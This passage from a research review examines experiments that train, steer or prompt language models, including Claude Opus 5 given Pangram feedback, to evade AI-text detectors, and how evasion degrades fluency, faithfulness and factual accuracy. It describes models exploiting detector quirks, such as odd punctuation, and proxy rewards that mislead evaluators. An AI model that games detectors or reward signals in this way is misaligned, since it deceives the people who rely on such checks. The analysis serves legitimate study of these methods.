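| Adapter, no KL penalty | 80.3% | 559 | 0.377 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.106 | 58.3 |
| Adapter, β = 0.05 | 9.1% | 554 | 0.454 | 0.311 | 0.158 | 0.055 | 47.6 |
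| Adapter, β = 0.10 | 0% | 557 | 0.473 | 0.336 | 0.144 | 0.050 | 44.4 |

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The next column gives the proportion of words that occur only once. The repetition columns show how often sequences of two or three words recur within a text. Reading ease is the Flesch score, which is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences.

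In the most evasive model, texts became 32% shorter and the type-token ratio fell from 0.478 to 0.414. Shortening a text normally raises this ratio, because common words such as "the" and "of" recur more as a text gets longer. If the untrained model had stopped after 374 words, its ratio would probably have been above 0.478. Multiplying average length by average ratio gives roughly 263 different words per text before training and 155 after, a drop of 41%. Repeated word pairs also increased, from 0.138 to 0.223, even though a shorter text has fewer opportunities to repeat itself.

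Part of the fall in vocabulary could reflect the model writing more like people, since human texts had lower type-token ratios than machine texts in every genre in Jabarian and Imas's audit. Statistics for human answers to the same prompts would have settled the question, but Tommasel and Rodriguez don't report them. The repetition is harder to defend, especially in the model with β = 0.10, where the figure for word pairs rose to 0.361.

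Reading ease improved in every trained model. In the most evasive one, the improvement must come from shorter words, because the sentences didn't get shorter. They averaged about 25 words before training and 27 after, estimated by dividing the average number of words by the average number of sentences.

A stronger KL penalty didn't guarantee better prose. When the researchers trained all the weights with no penalty, the model's output collapsed into repeated tokens, and they left that version out of their results. At β = 0.5 or 1, the penalty overwhelmed the reward, and the model learned little about evasion. Between these extremes, the model with β = 0.10 had a smaller vocabulary and much more repetition than the one with β = 0.05, even though a higher β should keep the writing closer to the original. The paper reports one run at each setting, so this difference may be chance.

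The 98.5% evasion rate also depends on repeated attempts. With only one draft per prompt, 59.1% of the same model's texts passed. For the adapter trained with no KL penalty, the rate fell from 80.3% to 30.3%. Training still accounted for most of the evasion, since the untrained model got only one of 66 texts past the classifier under the ten-draft procedure. But the changes in length and vocabulary may partly reflect which drafts the detector selected, as well as what the model had learned to write.

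The two entries placed sixth and seventh against the contest's unseen detectors. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model may have exploited patterns specific to their substitute detector, and that evasion doesn't necessarily make writing more human-like.

### Rewards that also protect meaning

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to paraphrase machine-written texts, rewarding it for evading two detectors (weight 1) and for staying similar to the original (weight 0.1). They tested the rewrites on those two detectors and two others, each set to flag 1% of human texts. On average, the detectors caught 45% of the original machine texts, 28% of paraphrases produced without detector feedback, and 2.4% of the trained model's rewrites.

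The rewrites were much worse than the plain paraphrases. With GPT-5-nano as the judge, they scored 2.51 out of 5 for language quality and 2.64 for similarity of meaning, while the plain paraphrases scored 3.78 and 4.06.

The similarity measure used in training fell only slightly despite this loss, from an average of 0.974 for the plain paraphrases to 0.901 for the trained model's rewrites. Ranganath and Ramesh also ran a stricter test, in which another model estimated how likely each text was to follow logically from the other. They kept the lower of the two probabilities, which averaged 0.967 for the plain paraphrases and 0.316 for the rewrites. A rewrite that omits half of the original would score badly on this test, because the missing half doesn't follow from what remains. The measure used in training compares texts as wholes, so its score can stay high despite such omissions.

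*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such an omission. Given a five-sentence news item about an Olympic rower whom Snoop Dogg had mistakenly congratulated on winning gold, Ranganath and Ramesh's model returned a single sentence that didn't mention Snoop Dogg.

In their own experiment, Wang, Shen and colleagues required rewrites to stay faithful to the original texts by setting a minimum average similarity. During training, the weight on faithfulness rose when the rewrites fell below that minimum and dropped when they met it. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts in context. When they swapped two names so that Marcus gave Alicia the camera instead of the other way round, BERTScore fell by 8%, while a measure based on whole sentences fell by only 0.3%.

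The table compares training on the detector's score alone, on faithfulness alone, and on the detector's score with a minimum BERTScore of 0.85. An AI judge rated how well each rewrite preserved the original meaning. The original texts had an average perplexity of 20.3.

| Method | BERTScore | Evasion rate | Meaning preserved (out of 5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 4.96 | 16.3 |
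| Detector score only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 4.89 | 20.9 |
| Detector score, BERTScore at least 0.85 | 0.857 | 72.5% | 4.94 | 20.6 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.993 | 0.8% | 4.99 | 19.5 |

Requiring the model to preserve meaning reduced the evasion rate by 17 percentage points. The constrained model's rewrites were about as close to the originals as plain paraphrases were, but they evaded detection 24 times as often, so the reward must have affected which changes the model made more than how many. In a smaller test, raising the minimum BERTScore lowered the average human score from 0.867 at a minimum of 0.80 to 0.707 at 0.85 and 0.019 at 0.90, where the rewrites had to stay closer to the originals than ordinary paraphrases do.

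By these measures, even the unconstrained model did little damage. But the judge's scale covered only meaning, so a clumsy rewrite that differed in "wording or structure" could still get full marks. The news item about the rower shows what such a scale can miss. The version by the model trained only on the detector's score ends "and, clarified she'd actually finished 20th, not won, gold", yet the detector gave it a human score of 1.000. Another model, whose training gave faithfulness a small fixed weight, scattered commas and dashes through its version in the same way and also scored 1.000. These two examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the detector rewarded odd punctuation. The odd punctuation didn't show up in average perplexity, which was 20.9 against 20.3 for the originals.

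Models that write from scratch have no original text to stay faithful to, so Wang, Chen and colleagues limited the loss of quality in *Humanizing the Machine* by adjusting how strongly they steered the models. They trained small models against a detector, then used the resulting changes to steer larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. BERTScore, one of their two measures of quality, fell by 0.006 to 0.015. The other was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text. Overlap in single words fell by 8% to 10%, and overlap in word pairs by 9% to 22%.

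The paper describes quality as preserved, but the losses are small partly because the researchers limited them to 0.02 for BERTScore and 0.03 for single-word overlap in these results. In a separate comparison, larger reductions in a detector's AUROC came with larger losses on both measures. Neither measure is a good test of open-ended writing, because an excellent continuation of a story may share few words with the reference.

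### A case where the detector reward seemed to help

*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (Zheng, 2026) reports a contrary result for Chinese text. Zheng collected 436,000 human-written texts from social media, news and academic abstracts, had a language model rewrite each in an AI style, and trained a system to recover the human version from the AI one. The main objective was to match the human wording, and a detector's score was a second objective with a weight of only 0.1. Users can set how strongly the finished system rewrites a text.

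To isolate the effect of the detector reward, Zheng trained another version without it and compared the two at two rewriting strengths.

| Version | Strength | Evasion rate | Similarity to source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With detector reward | 6.5 | 79.7% | 0.935 | 21.1 |
| Without | 6.5 | 89.4% | 0.928 | 26.4 |
| With detector reward | 7.0 | 94.6% | 0.928 | 21.2 |
| Without | 7.0 | 92.4% | 0.921 | 26.1 |

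Removing the reward raised perplexity by about five points and slightly lowered similarity. The comparison is complicated because the evasion rates differ at each strength. But two rows have the same similarity (0.928), and of those, the version with the reward had a higher evasion rate and lower perplexity.

The main system also trained for 100,000 steps, while the versions in the comparison tests trained for 60,000, which might explain some of the difference. Longer training is less likely to explain all of it, because another 60,000-step version, which kept the detector reward but learned only from social media posts, had a perplexity of 22.5 at strength 7.0. That is much closer to the main system's 21.2 than to 26.1.

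Zheng suggests that the reward leads the system to change style rather than content. The small weight on the detector's score probably matters too. Most of the training signal came from real human sentences, and the score only adjusted what the system learned from them. In the experiments where quality clearly fell, the models had no human text to imitate during the reward training and were trained mainly or only to improve the detector's score.

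Whether this counts as an improvement in the writing depends on what perplexity measures. Human texts in Zheng's collection averaged 16.5, the AI versions 10.7, and a plain rewrite by a language model 9.5. If lower perplexity meant better prose, the plain rewrite would be the best of the three and the human originals the worst. Zheng treats the system's perplexity of about 21 as desirable because human writing contains less predictable words, but treats the rise to 26 without the reward as damage.

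These positions are compatible if the aim is to get close to the human average. The reward roughly halved the gap to that average, from 9.6 points to 4.7. But matching an average is a weak test, since a text could reach the human average of 16.5 by mixing stock phrases with a few bizarre words.

Ranganath and Ramesh's results also show that text with lower perplexity can be worse in quality. AuthorMist, an earlier rewriter trained against one detector, produced text with an average perplexity of 18.9, compared with 24.6 for plain paraphrases, but the AI judge rated its language lower, at 3.15 against 3.78. Ranganath and Ramesh's own model had a perplexity of 149 and an even lower rating of 2.51. Very high perplexity is therefore a useful warning that text may have broken down, but a difference of five points between two readable texts is much weaker evidence about their quality.

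### Human ratings and model size

These experiments isolate the effect of the reward well because the starting model and the prompts stay the same. They provide much weaker evidence about whether readers would notice or mind the changes.

Nicks and colleagues ran the most direct test with human readers. They made 182 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair had the same opening, but one was written by the original Llama-2 and the other by a version trained against Originality.ai. Two paid readers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which passage. Readers preferred the original model's text in 61% of the judgements. Both readers chose it for 41% of the pairs, both chose the trained model's text for 19%, and they disagreed on the other 40%.

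This is a modest but statistically significant loss of quality, and the researchers note that GPT-4 had found a gain of similar size. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-4 had judged models trained against RoBERTa-large. Still, it seems risky to rely on an AI judge alone for differences this small. The passages were 128 tokens long, too short to reveal tiresome mannerisms.

Zheng also used human readers, but to compare rewriting strengths. Four native Chinese speakers rated rewrites of 100 texts on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing the strength. When the strength rose from 6.5 to 7.0, they rated the text as more human-like (3.54 to 3.96) but lower for fluency (4.02 to 3.81), preservation of content (4.08 to 3.68) and overall quality (3.89 to 3.72). They didn't rate the version trained without the detector reward, so their scores can't show whether the reward itself helped.

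The other 2026 experiments used automatic measures or AI judges. Tommasel and Rodriguez call for human evaluation. Their models would be good candidates because readers could judge whether the shorter, plainer and more repetitive texts are worse.

Another limitation is that text quality has been measured only in models of up to 13 billion parameters when the training directly used a detector's score, and the evidence on how size affects the outcome is mixed. Nicks and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama-2 against the same detector, and the two evaded it about equally well (AUROCs of 0.28 and 0.26). GPT-4 rated the larger model's text better in 72.8% of comparisons, but the larger model probably wrote better before training, so this doesn't show that it lost less quality. Schneider and colleagues, working with smaller models, found the larger ones harder to train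 and warned that the larger models' output might get worse.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model, uses rubrics (written grading criteria) as the reward instead of a detector's score. Like a detector, the rubrics are based on differences between human and machine text, but the human texts are by expert writers. One model learns to produce rubrics that separate the expert texts from the current model's output as widely as possible. The process repeats until no clear gap remains, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the writer to score well on the rubrics.

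The paper reports large gains in quality over the starting model on sections of academic papers, continuations of prize-winning fiction and Wikipedia sections. According to the paper, the rubrics may be biased towards the model that helped to produce them and don't fully capture expert quality. The method differs from a fixed detector reward in its choice of human texts, its use of explicit criteria and its repeated updating, so the gains can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

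## Experiments that rewrite text or show the writer its detector score

Other experiments keep the writing model's weights fixed. Researchers either show the model its detector score so that it can revise its drafts, or have a second program rewrite the finished text. They then compare the result with what the model would otherwise have written.

### Showing Claude Opus 5 its detector score

Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, compared three ways of getting Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, to write. In the first, they gave it only the task. In the second, they also asked for prose that reads as human, with a varied rhythm and small imperfections. In the third, the model could check its drafts with Pangram 4 up to 15 times per text and revise them. They told it to get each text classified as human while keeping the writing "genuinely good".

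Opus 5 did four kinds of task, each with its own measure of quality. It wrote stories of about 500 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether they were coherent. It answered questions about a supplied document, and two other models checked whether the document supported every sentence of the answer. Grounded accuracy is the share of answers that passed. It responded to requests with conditions that a program could check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. It also answered health questions, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers against lists of criteria. The AI score is Pangram's estimate of how much of a text is machine-written, so a lower score means Pangram judged more of the text to be human.

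| Condition | Examples per task | Story coherence | Grounded accuracy | Instructions followed | Health answers | Average quality | Average AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 100 | 1.000 | 0.823 | 0.960 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.774 |
| Asked for human-sounding prose | 100 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.970 | 0.638 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Given Pangram's score | 30 | 1.000 | 0.683 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.748 |

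Access to Pangram barely lowered the average AI score, from 0.774 to 0.748. Grounded accuracy and the health score both dropped by more than a tenth of the scale, but instruction following improved slightly. Opus 5 averaged 0.820 when the researchers called it directly, without the agent software that lets it search files and check its work. Trying to lower the detector score reduced quality about as much as removing that software did.

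The results with Pangram's score come from only 30 examples per task, compared with 100 for the other two conditions. The 95% intervals are about 0.56 to 0.80 for grounded accuracy and 0.48 to 0.68 for health answers, and both overlap with the intervals for Opus 5 alone. The 30 health questions may also have been harder than average. In a separate comparison on 30 health questions, Opus 5 alone scored 0.668 instead of 0.703. If those were the same questions, the choice of examples would explain about 30% of the drop in the health score.

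The perfect score for following instructions is even weaker evidence of a gain. A model that satisfies every condition in 96% of requests has a 29% chance of doing so in all 30. Opus 5 alone also scored 1.000 under a more lenient version of the checking program.

Asking for human-sounding prose without showing a detector score reduced grounded accuracy to 0.672, about the same as with the score. This result is firmer than the one with the score because it comes from 100 examples and its interval (0.60 to 0.74) lies entirely below the interval for Opus 5 alone (0.77 to 0.87). Most of the drop in grounded accuracy therefore seems to come from trying to sound human, which both conditions required, rather than from the score. Health answers were worse with the score than with the request alone, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

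Asking Opus 5 for human-sounding prose also made its answers about documents easier to detect, raising their average AI score from 0.130 to 0.308. The score was low without the request because the answers borrowed much of their wording from the documents. One plausible explanation for the rise is that the model quoted less and rephrased more, which would also have given it more chances to misstate a fact. Dhingra and Pruthi didn't test this.

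The health answers scored lower mostly because they were less complete. When Opus 5 had access to Pangram, the completeness score fell from 0.586 to 0.372, while the accuracy score fell only from 0.782 to 0.758. The answers weren't any shorter (a median of 650 words with Pangram and 644 without), so the model must have used its words for something other than what the criteria required.

Pangram's feedback probably helped so little because it hardly varied. Most of the drafts Opus 5 submitted had an AI score close to 1, so the scores gave it little information about which changes helped. A model in training has the same problem when its scores are bunched together. According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram had already found in its own technical report that giving a model access to the detector didn't help it evade detection.

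### What paraphrasing did to the same answers

Dhingra and Pruthi also ran Opus 5's finished answers through two paraphrasing systems. One was DIPPER, a model from 2023. The other, from *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), rewrites a text several times, each time starting from the previous version.

| Version of the answers | Story coherence | Grounded accuracy | Instructions followed | Health answers | Average quality | Average AI score |
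|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 1.000 | 0.823 | 0.960 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.774 |
| DIPPER | 0.918 | 0.015 | 0.222 | 0.509 | 0.416 | 0.767 |
| Repeated rewriting, 5 rounds | 0.947 | 0.025 | 0.190 | 0.540 | 0.425 | 0.516 |
| Repeated rewriting, 10 rounds | 0.885 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.414 | 0.371 | 0.437 |

Rewriting with DIPPER halved average quality but left Pangram's AI score almost unchanged, so the loss can't be simply a result of making the text sound more human. Rewriting a finished answer in itself lowers its quality when the rewriter can't see the document or instructions behind it.

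Grounded accuracy collapsed partly because a single unsupported claim makes an answer fail, even if most of its content survives rewriting. If an answer contains 20 claims and rewriting has a 17% chance of distorting each one independently, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.83²⁰, or about 2.4%, which is close to the result after five rounds.

One of the questions was how many copies of Mario Kart 8 Deluxe had been sold. Opus 5 correctly quoted the document's description of the game as "55-million-selling". Five rounds of rewriting preserved the number but added an invented quotation from Nintendo and a claim that its Switch console "can run all the games from the Wii U", although the document described the Switch as a clean break with earlier consoles. These errors brought no benefit, because the original answer already had an AI score of 0.

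Paraphrasing made answers worse at following precise instructions because the paraphraser received only the answer, not the user's request. One request was for exactly nine very short bullet points about the atomic nucleus, and the paraphraser turned them into a long paragraph. Another was for a poem in lower case, and the paraphraser turned it into prose with capital letters.

Scores for health answers fell less because each score is an average over many criteria, so one mistake doesn't cancel everything else. Accuracy fell from 0.782 to 0.512 over ten rounds, but the communication score fell from 0.623 to 0.011. The rewritten answers had become very hard to follow.

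Changes in meaning matter much less in stories than in factual answers. If a rewrite turns a delivery truck into a bus, the story is slightly different but not wrong, and the coherence test only measures whether its parts fit together. The same change can make a factual answer false, because the answer has to agree with something outside the text.

The coherence scores also make the rewritten stories look better than they are. One of Opus 5's stories opened with a voice that "was warm the way vending machines are warm". After five rounds of rewriting, the opening had become "sound of a vending machine", followed by a long run of clauses with hardly any punctuation. The AI judge still called the story coherent, and the story's AI score had dropped from 1.00 to 0.43, so a reader who saw only these two results would think the rewriting had worked well.

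### An AI judge that rewarded rough prose

Dhingra and Pruthi originally had a more detailed measure of story quality, a 1-to-7 rating by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided not to rely on it because its results conflicted with their own reading of the stories.

| Stories | Quality rating (1 to 7) | Average AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 5.60 | 1.000 |
| Asked for human-sounding prose | 5.80 | 1.000 |
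| Given Pangram's score | 6.17 | 0.960 |
| DIPPER | 5.86 | 0.974 |
| Repeated rewriting, 5 rounds | 6.02 | 0.878 |
| Repeated rewriting, 10 rounds | 5.83 | 0.728 |

The stories Opus 5 wrote normally got the lowest rating of the six sets in the table, lower even than stories from which a paraphraser had removed the paragraph breaks and much of the punctuation. The stories Opus 5 revised with Pangram's help got the highest. Taken at face value, the table would be good evidence that steering by a detector improves creative writing.

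The likely cause is the scoring guide given to the judge. The guide came from an earlier project that assembled stories from fragments of human writing, and Dhingra and Pruthi say it favours "rough, fragmented or unusual" prose over polished prose. The problem may therefore lie more in these instructions than in how language models generally judge prose. But the judge didn't reward every kind of roughness. It gave the stories from that earlier project an average score of 2.46, and raw stories from a base model 2.30.

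This kind of bias is a particular problem in research on detectors. Roughness can both lower a text's AI score and raise its quality rating, so the two measures appear to confirm each other when both reflect the same superficial feature. A judge with the opposite bias, towards polished assistant prose, could give lower ratings to text that had improved.

Replacing the rating with coherence avoided the bias, but the coherence scores can't show whether Pangram's feedback made Opus 5's stories better or worse, because all three versions scored a perfect 1.000. GPT-4.1's ratings don't help either, since it gave all three 6.99 or 7.00 out of 7. The losses in the Opus 5 comparison are in accuracy and usefulness. It is still unknown whether the stories became more enjoyable to read, and the researchers based their judgement that the ratings were wrong on their own reading, not on a blind test.

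### How meaning drifts over repeated rewriting

Small changes to the wording often have little effect on a detector. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had a small model rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections, first lightly and then heavily. They measured how well five classifiers could distinguish the rewrites from human answers. Light rewriting made the texts easier to detect in nine of the ten comparisons, perhaps because the rewriter added habits of its own. Heavy rewriting, which permitted minor grammatical slips, made them harder to detect in eight of the ten, but AUROC never fell below 0.85 in those eight. They didn't measure the quality of the texts, but their results suggest why people who want to evade detection end up making larger changes.

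Xu and colleagues measured how larger changes affect meaning. They put 256 machine-written passages, including news stories, scientific abstracts and book summaries, through ten rounds of rewriting. After each round, GPTZero and Pangram scored how human the texts seemed, and GPT-5-nano rated from 0 to 10 how much of the original meaning remained. As the human scores rose, the meaning ratings gradually fell. The same pattern appeared with rewriting models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Very small models did worst, but above about 4 billion parameters, extra size made little difference.

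GPT-4.1-nano was an exception. When Xu and colleagues adapted it for the same job, it preserved meaning well through all ten rounds, but the human scores stayed low. This suggests that ordinary competent paraphrasing isn't enough to pass.

The paper prints several passages at different stages, and they show how lenient the meaning ratings are. A news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle still got 9 out of 10 after ten rounds. By then, the rewriting had changed the date of a criticism of London's police from 2016 to November 2018 and added a claim that someone had filmed the officers. In a story about Google closing a printing service, the first round replaced a short statement by the company with a longer, invented one, and that version also got 9.

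These examples help explain why meaning ratings fell gradually while grounded accuracy in the Opus 5 answers collapsed almost completely. A general meaning rating reflects that a text is still about the same sandcastle, but the text would fail a check of every claim because its date is wrong. Meaning ratings of 8 or 9 are therefore weak evidence that a rewrite is safe to publish.

They don't guarantee readable prose either. After ten rounds, an abstract about random matrices contained the phrase "These results are used in the non-Hermitian in physics", yet its meaning rating was 8. GPTZero's human score for the abstract rose from 0% to 99.9%, while Pangram's stayed at 0%. A summary of a novel got a meaning rating of 6. Its heroine had changed from a young woman into "a little girl", and both detectors' human scores had risen from 0% to 100%.

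### The quality of commercial humanizers

Students and marketers are more likely to use commercial humanizers than research systems. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) sorted 19 humanizers and paraphrasers by fluency and faithfulness, placing eight in the best group, four in the middle and seven in the worst. The worst tools produced garbled sentences, typos, strings of question marks and citations to works that don't exist. All three researchers worked for Pangram, which sells a detector that these tools are meant to defeat, but they published notes on each tool.

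They then had GPT-4o choose whether the original machine text or its humanized version was more fluent and coherent, using 25 samples for each tool. If humanizing had no effect on fluency, GPT-4o should choose the humanized version about half the time. It did so 26% of the time for the best tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. Because GPT-4o may favour polished prose like its own, the 26% could overstate the loss of fluency for the best tools. That bias is less likely to account for the 3%, given the nonsense in the samples.

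Rewritten text can also be fluent but inaccurate. Masrour and colleagues placed DIPPER in their best group and described its changes as restrained. The same system reduced the grounded accuracy of Opus 5's answers from 0.823 to 0.015.

A newer audit, *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), directly checked facts in the output of 11 commercial humanizers in October 2026. Twenty of the source texts contained numbers, names or phrases in quotation marks, and a program checked whether these survived. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were only sample wording or terms, so altering them didn't necessarily make the text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%, and ten of the 11 tools had rates of 20% or more.

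The program flagged some changes wrongly and missed others. A second AI system agreed with 84% of the changes that the program flagged in a sample. The program checked only whether a value still appeared somewhere in the text, so it missed a rewrite that changed advice to rest for "2–3 days before the event" into advice to take it easy the day before, because the number 2 appeared elsewhere.

If evasion required distortion, the tools that evaded detectors best should have altered the most facts. The results of Wang and colleagues lean that way, with a correlation of −0.46 between keeping details and evading detectors, but the 95% interval runs from −0.65 to 0.08. Individual tools vary a great deal:

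| Tool | Average human score, seven detectors | Texts with an altered detail |
|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 0.96 | 13 of 20 |
| UndetectedGPT | 0.87 | 7 of 20 |
| Undetectable AI | 0.13 | 11 of 20 |

Undetectable AI damaged over half of the texts and still failed to get most of its output past the detectors. UndetectedGPT evaded them far more often and altered fewer texts. Pangram reports a clearer trade-off between fluency and evasion, with its detector more likely to catch humanized text that reads well. That claim covers only Pangram's own product and concerns readability, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure.

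They also tested a free rewriting model with 12 billion parameters on prose from US government agencies. It kept at least 97% of the numbers and 98% of the names, much better than the commercial tools, though those were tested on different texts. But it did little to help the texts evade detection. On average, four detectors caught about 23% of the machine-written drafts and 26% of the rewrites. Only the strongest detector did worse on the rewrites, catching 57% of them compared with 73% of the drafts.

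### Evasion with less damage

Another approach in the paper by Dhingra and Pruthi lowered the average AI score from 0.774 to 0.245 with smaller losses in quality. Average task quality was 0.831, against 0.871 for Opus 5 alone. Grounded accuracy was 0.875 and instruction following was 0.940, neither clearly different from Opus 5 alone. Scores fell on the other two tasks, from 0.703 to 0.620 for health answers and from 1.000 to 0.888 for story coherence. The stories' rating on a 1-to-7 scale also fell, from 5.60 to 4.47, although paraphrasing and access to Pangram had raised it. The researchers read the stories and found that some meandered and drifted off topic.

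## Ratings and reader studies: whether human-looking text is better text

Training a model on a detector's score can improve its writing at first only if the model's more human-looking texts are already its better ones. Ratings of text that nobody optimised against a detector give some evidence on whether they are, and the answer depends on the reader.

### Ratings of text from older open models

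A decoding method is a rule for choosing each next word from the probabilities a language model assigns. Many methods consider only the most probable words. Top-k sampling, for example, draws from the k most probable.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often such limits would rule out the words people use. They ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and recorded each token's rank in the model's predictions. Setting k = 10 would have excluded about 18% of the tokens, and k = 50 about 8%. In a smaller analysis with three GPT-2 models, k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

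These figures suggest one reason human-looking text might be better. People sometimes choose an exact but unusual word, which a model restricted to its top ten candidates would miss. But a model that can choose less likely words will also produce some that don't fit. As Garcés Arias and colleagues point out, probability alone can't separate rare words that suit the context from those that don't.

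They then compared 300 human quality ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with a classifier's estimate of how likely each text was to be machine-written. The classifier measured only how predictable the text was to a reference model and how varied its word sequences were. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.097 (p = 0.092). Better texts looked very slightly more machine-like, but a correlation this small could easily be chance. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.21, so a strong relationship in either direction is unlikely. Using this classifier as a reward would probably have little effect on quality in the first steps of training.

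The averages for different decoding methods show a similar pattern. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, was the easiest method to detect (average AUROC 0.997) and got the lowest average rating, 2.00. Contrastive search, which penalises repetition, averaged 2.30, almost a full point below the 3.26 for human texts, even though some of its settings were the hardest in the study to detect, with an AUROC as low as 0.53. This comparison is loose, because the rating covers all settings of contrastive search, and most of them were easy to detect (average AUROC 0.981).

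The classifier's estimates didn't track quality across the 300 ratings, but it did give a high probability of machine authorship to both a repetitive and a garbled continuation of the same Wikipedia article about a military officer. With beam search, Llama 3.1 wrote that the officer was appointed to command one battalion after another, and the classifier's estimate was 1.00. With contrastive search, Qwen 2 produced broken words such as "AFRica coun trie s", and the estimate was 0.88.

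The models date from 2019 to 2024, and their text could break down in ways that are now uncommon. The classifier was also much cruder than Pangram. The near-zero correlation is good evidence about simple statistical detectors and older models, but weak evidence about current assistants.

A change in decoding may sometimes both improve writing and make it harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested rules that let a model choose any word above a minimum probability, which gives it more options when many words would fit. With Qwen2-7B, the most permissive of these rules lowered AUROC by 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the classifier. With GPT2-XL, some settings made detection harder and others made it easier. The researchers didn't collect quality ratings for these texts, but they cite earlier human evaluations that favoured one of the rules.

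### Human scores for incoherent text

Commercial detectors can give poor writing very high human scores even when no one is trying to evade them. Xu and colleagues had the base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B continue from the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages. Pangram gave the base model's continuations an average human score of 98.8% and the assistant version's 17.1%. GPTZero's scores were 96.7% and 30.3%. The researchers found similar gaps with Qwen3-8B and when a machine had written the opening sentence.

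They didn't measure the quality of these continuations. Dhingra and Pruthi did measure it for another base model, OLMo-2-32B, which they prompted with two examples of each kind of task. They used the same quality measures as for Opus 5, and lower AI scores again mean more human-looking text.

| Task for the base model | Quality | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (coherence) | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| Following instructions | 0.450 | 0.602 |
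| Health answers | 0.133 | 0.852 |

Pangram classified most of the story text as human, but the AI judge rated hardly any of the stories as coherent. The health answers were also poor, yet Pangram classified most of that text as machine-written. Bad writing from the same model could therefore get a high or a low AI score, depending on the task.

Dhingra and Pruthi also scored stories that the earlier project had assembled mostly from fragments of human writing. These had an average AI score of 0.100 and a coherence score of 0.141. Pangram was largely right about them, since people had written most of the words. But the fragments didn't fit together, which the AI score doesn't measure.

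The coherence scores depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 14% of the assembled stories coherent, while GPT-4.1, given the same instructions, found 83% coherent. The base model's weakness doesn't depend on the choice of judge, though. When a program checked whether the models had followed instructions, the base model succeeded less than half as often as Opus 5.

Detectors may also be getting better at recognising base models. Pangram 4 flagged seven of 30 continuations by the base Llama-3-8B model as AI-written and three as mixed, with an average AI score of 0.282 across all 30. Dhingra and Pruthi used different prompts from Xu and colleagues, so the newer detector may not be the only reason for the change.

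In the same test, larger base models usually looked more human. The average AI score fell from 0.267 for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 to 0.033 for the 32-billion version, and from 0.167 for the smaller Gemma-3 model to 0.085 for the larger one. Larger base models also tend to write better, since they predict human text more accurately. Among models trained only to imitate human text, quality can therefore rise as the AI score falls. This pattern does not hold between a base model and an assistant, because post-training makes a model more useful while moving its prose away from ordinary human text.

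### Preference training and detectability

The reward models used in post-training give each text a number, r. Their predictions about two answers to the same prompt, A and B, follow from these numbers:

probability that people prefer A = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 0.73.

Lee, Tack and Shin, in *ReMoDetect* (2024), scored human and assistant texts with an existing reward model and found that the assistants' texts usually scored higher. Used as a detector without further training, the reward model distinguished GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.928, which was better than two established methods (0.855 and 0.809) but worse than Fast-DetectGPT (0.961). Its average AUROC across GPT-4's stories, news and biomedical answers was lower, at 0.790. Three other reward models also scored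 assistants' stories higher than human ones.

The assistants' texts may have been better by the standards of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, in which case pushing an assistant back towards ordinary human prose would remove some of what those people liked. Or the assistants may have learned to exploit features that reward models overvalue, as the language models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues compare their result to a Go program that trains to win and ends up beating human experts, but winning is the actual goal in Go, whereas a reward model only predicts what readers would prefer. No readers judged the texts behind this result, so it can't show which explanation is right.

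Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model to score machine text even higher, which raised its average AUROC on GPT-4's texts to 0.979 but meant that its score no longer measured preference alone. They suggest that developers could use the reward model to train language models whose scores vary as widely as those of human texts. A language model would then have to match the variation in human writing instead of making every text score as human as possible.

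Xu and Zubiaga tested three versions of Llama-7B: the original model, one trained on example answers, and one trained on example answers and then with RLHF. They measured instruction following by win rate, which is how often a GPT-4-based judge preferred the model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Instruction following | Original model | Trained on examples | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1.1% | 9.4% | 20.6% |
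| AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Quality and detectability both rose at each stage, so ranking the three versions by how human they looked would have reversed their order of usefulness.

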